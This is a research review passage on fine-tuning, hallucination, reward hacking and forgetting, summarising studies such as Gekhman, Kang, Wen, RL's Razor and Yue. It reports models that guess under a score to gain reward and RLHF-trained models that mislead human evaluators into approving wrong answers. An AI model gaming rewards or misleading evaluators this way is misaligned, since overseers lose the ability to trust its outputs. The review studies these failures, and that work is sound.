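Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how familiar PaLM 2-S was with each fact. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and for each set they took its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. This measures target rarity directly but coarsely, since an answer with a probability of nearly 2% could still be missing from 160 random samples.

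They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of facts from different categories and tested it on other questions, so it had to answer from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

| Base model's answers to the training questions | Test accuracy with early stopping | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
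| Only random samples ever right | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and most of the harm came after it had learned them. After 50 passes over unknown facts, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that the base model had answered reliably, compared with 95.6% when training was stopped early.

In mixed datasets, a simple formula described the test accuracy:

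accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned),

with both amounts as fractions of the whole dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, learning that half should cost about 4.2 points. Accuracy on such a dataset did fall by 4.2 points between early stopping and the end of training.

The model learned exactly the texts it was supposed to learn and then made more mistakes on other questions. The distant target therefore did damage here without rewarding a shortcut. The study covers one model and short factual answers.

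With early stopping, replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of all questions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, and correct answers fell from 43% to 36%.

#### What models fall back on

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mechanism for such errors. A model that can't work out the answer to an unfamiliar training question can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. It then gives that kind of answer when a new question is unfamiliar.

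A trivia question's unfamiliarity score was the number of wrong answers among 12 samples from Llama 2 7B. For multiple-choice questions, the score measured how low a probability the model gave the correct letter. In one experiment, the unfamiliar training questions had only B or C as correct answers. As new questions became less familiar, the fine-tuned model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

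They found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where a model can exploit a score. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options lost 1.75 points on average. When declining to answer also lost 3 points, the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When declining earned 0, it declined more often instead. If the developer wants answers based on knowledge, the guessing is reward hacking in the strict sense, and it became more common as honest success became less likely. But changing the reward for declining largely removed the guessing, even though the questions were just as unfamiliar.

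Kang and colleagues also trained models to write biographies and plot summaries. In biographies, the share of true statements was 47% after supervised fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, and 64% with a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar claims. For plot summaries, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. The ordinary reward model overrated false claims, but training with it still improved accuracy. The second reward model was also trained on outputs of the same base model the policy started from, so its advantage may come partly from more relevant training data.

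A model may make new errors by repeating newly learned answers, as well as by falling back on a general pattern. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes Sun and colleagues' finding that newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts. Researchers could compare the two explanations by checking how many of a model's new errors repeat answers from its training data.

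### When evaluators approve more but outputs do not improve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied proxy exploitation in the strict sense. In one task, models chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for their choice, and the proxy was a reward model trained on human judgments. In the other, models wrote a program, and the proxy was whether it passed the two easiest tests. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program.

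| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed proxy caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

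However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. A model that guessed on those questions could reach only about 57% accuracy. The reward model did not see the story, so it could hardly reward correct answers. Wen's team told Chandna, Fluri and Carroll that it withheld the story to reflect how little real evaluators can check.

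Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment in the second row with a newer model, a prompt that asked for reasoning first, and complete stories for both the trained model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the hacking disappeared. The rarity claim predicts this, since the full story made honest improvement possible. But the full story also let the reward model check answers, so the proxy improved too. Showing the full story only to the reward model would separate the two effects.

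They also tried the newer model with the shortened stories. It learned little, but it did not hack, which they define as accuracy falling while the proxy reward rises. By that definition, a model that becomes more persuasive without becoming less accurate isn't hacking. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment, although the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

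### Distance travelled and forgetting

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. When models trained by the two methods performed equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their other abilities.

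The KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models on the new task predicted forgetting well, whichever method the researchers used. A quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment, where the size of the weight changes explained at most 58%.

That experiment also shows that developers can choose a needlessly distant target. The network had to label images of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base network labels an even image "4" with a probability of 40%, each other even digit with 5%, and all odd digits together with 40%. Training it to give only even labels, in their original proportions, moves it 0.5 nats from the base network. Training it to always answer "0" is equally correct but moves it 3.0 nats. When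 Shenfeld and colleagues used the closest correct labels, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Their measure, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the base policy's outputs, while distance travelled, KL(π ‖ π₀), averages over the new policy's. Distance travelled also predicted forgetting well in the image experiment, explaining 93% of the variation. But the two can differ greatly when a rare exploit takes over, for example if training increases the exploit to half of all outputs and scales down everything else in proportion.

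| Exploit under the base policy | KL(π₀ ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 nats | 2.8 nats |
| 1 in a million | 0.69 nats | 6.2 nats |

The measure that best predicts forgetting is almost blind to how rare the exploit was.

Forgetting and hacking are also different failures. A model that forgets gets worse at tasks that the training did not score, which can happen even when every training example is correct. When a model hacks, its score on the trained task rises without a matching improvement in how well it does the task. This can happen without any forgetting, as when a chatbot learns to flatter but keeps all its other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study exploits, so their curve does not show that distance predicts hacking. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, distance predicted hacking poorly across different proxies.

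*RL's Razor* also includes a theorem that, under certain conditions, policy gradient methods converge to the policy closest to the original model among those that always earn reward. That policy would keep the original model's ratio of exploits to correct answers. But the theorem treats training as repeatedly refitting the model to its own successful outputs, whereas ordinary gradient steps can widen a small initial difference between how often the model produces each.

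### Can reinforcement learning reach a distant target?

Training can favor an honest solution over an exploit only if the model finds the honest solution. Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions that its base model lacks. They used *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can ever solve. For example, training could change a base model's success rate from 2% on every problem to 60% on half of them and zero on the rest.

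| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found milder versions of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

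Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 elementary problems that it rarely got right and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 elementary problems that a model solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, and its single attempts already succeeded 23.5% of the time, so these targets were not far from the base distribution. The paper adds that longer training can bring modest real improvements in reasoning.

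#### A few different decisions

A base model can be able to produce a solution but rarely make the decisions it requires. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

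Sampling the base model's most likely outputs more often did not consistently improve performance on these problems. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because such sampling favors probable solutions whether or not they are correct, while reinforcement learning favors solutions that earn reward.

#### Having the parts of a solution

Other researchers have found cases where reinforcement learning does teach models new skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the results depend on whether the base model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that had learned two functions, f and g, learned to compute f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning.

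In Qu's experiments with three small models and synthetic tasks, models that could do every step reliably still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. Given a modest number of worked examples combining the steps, the models produced some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then improved the models substantially. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order of training tasks can also help a model do more than its base model could. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that new behavior is most likely near the edge of what the base model can do.

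These experiments show why the effect of a problem's distance from the base distribution depends on the number of samples. If a model solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts on average, and gets 16 attempts in each of ten passes, it has a 1.6% chance of solving it even once. Training will therefore probably never reinforce the honest solution over an exploit unless learning on other problems helps. The experiments do not set a limit for frontier models, which have far more training and can use what they learn on one task to make progress on another.
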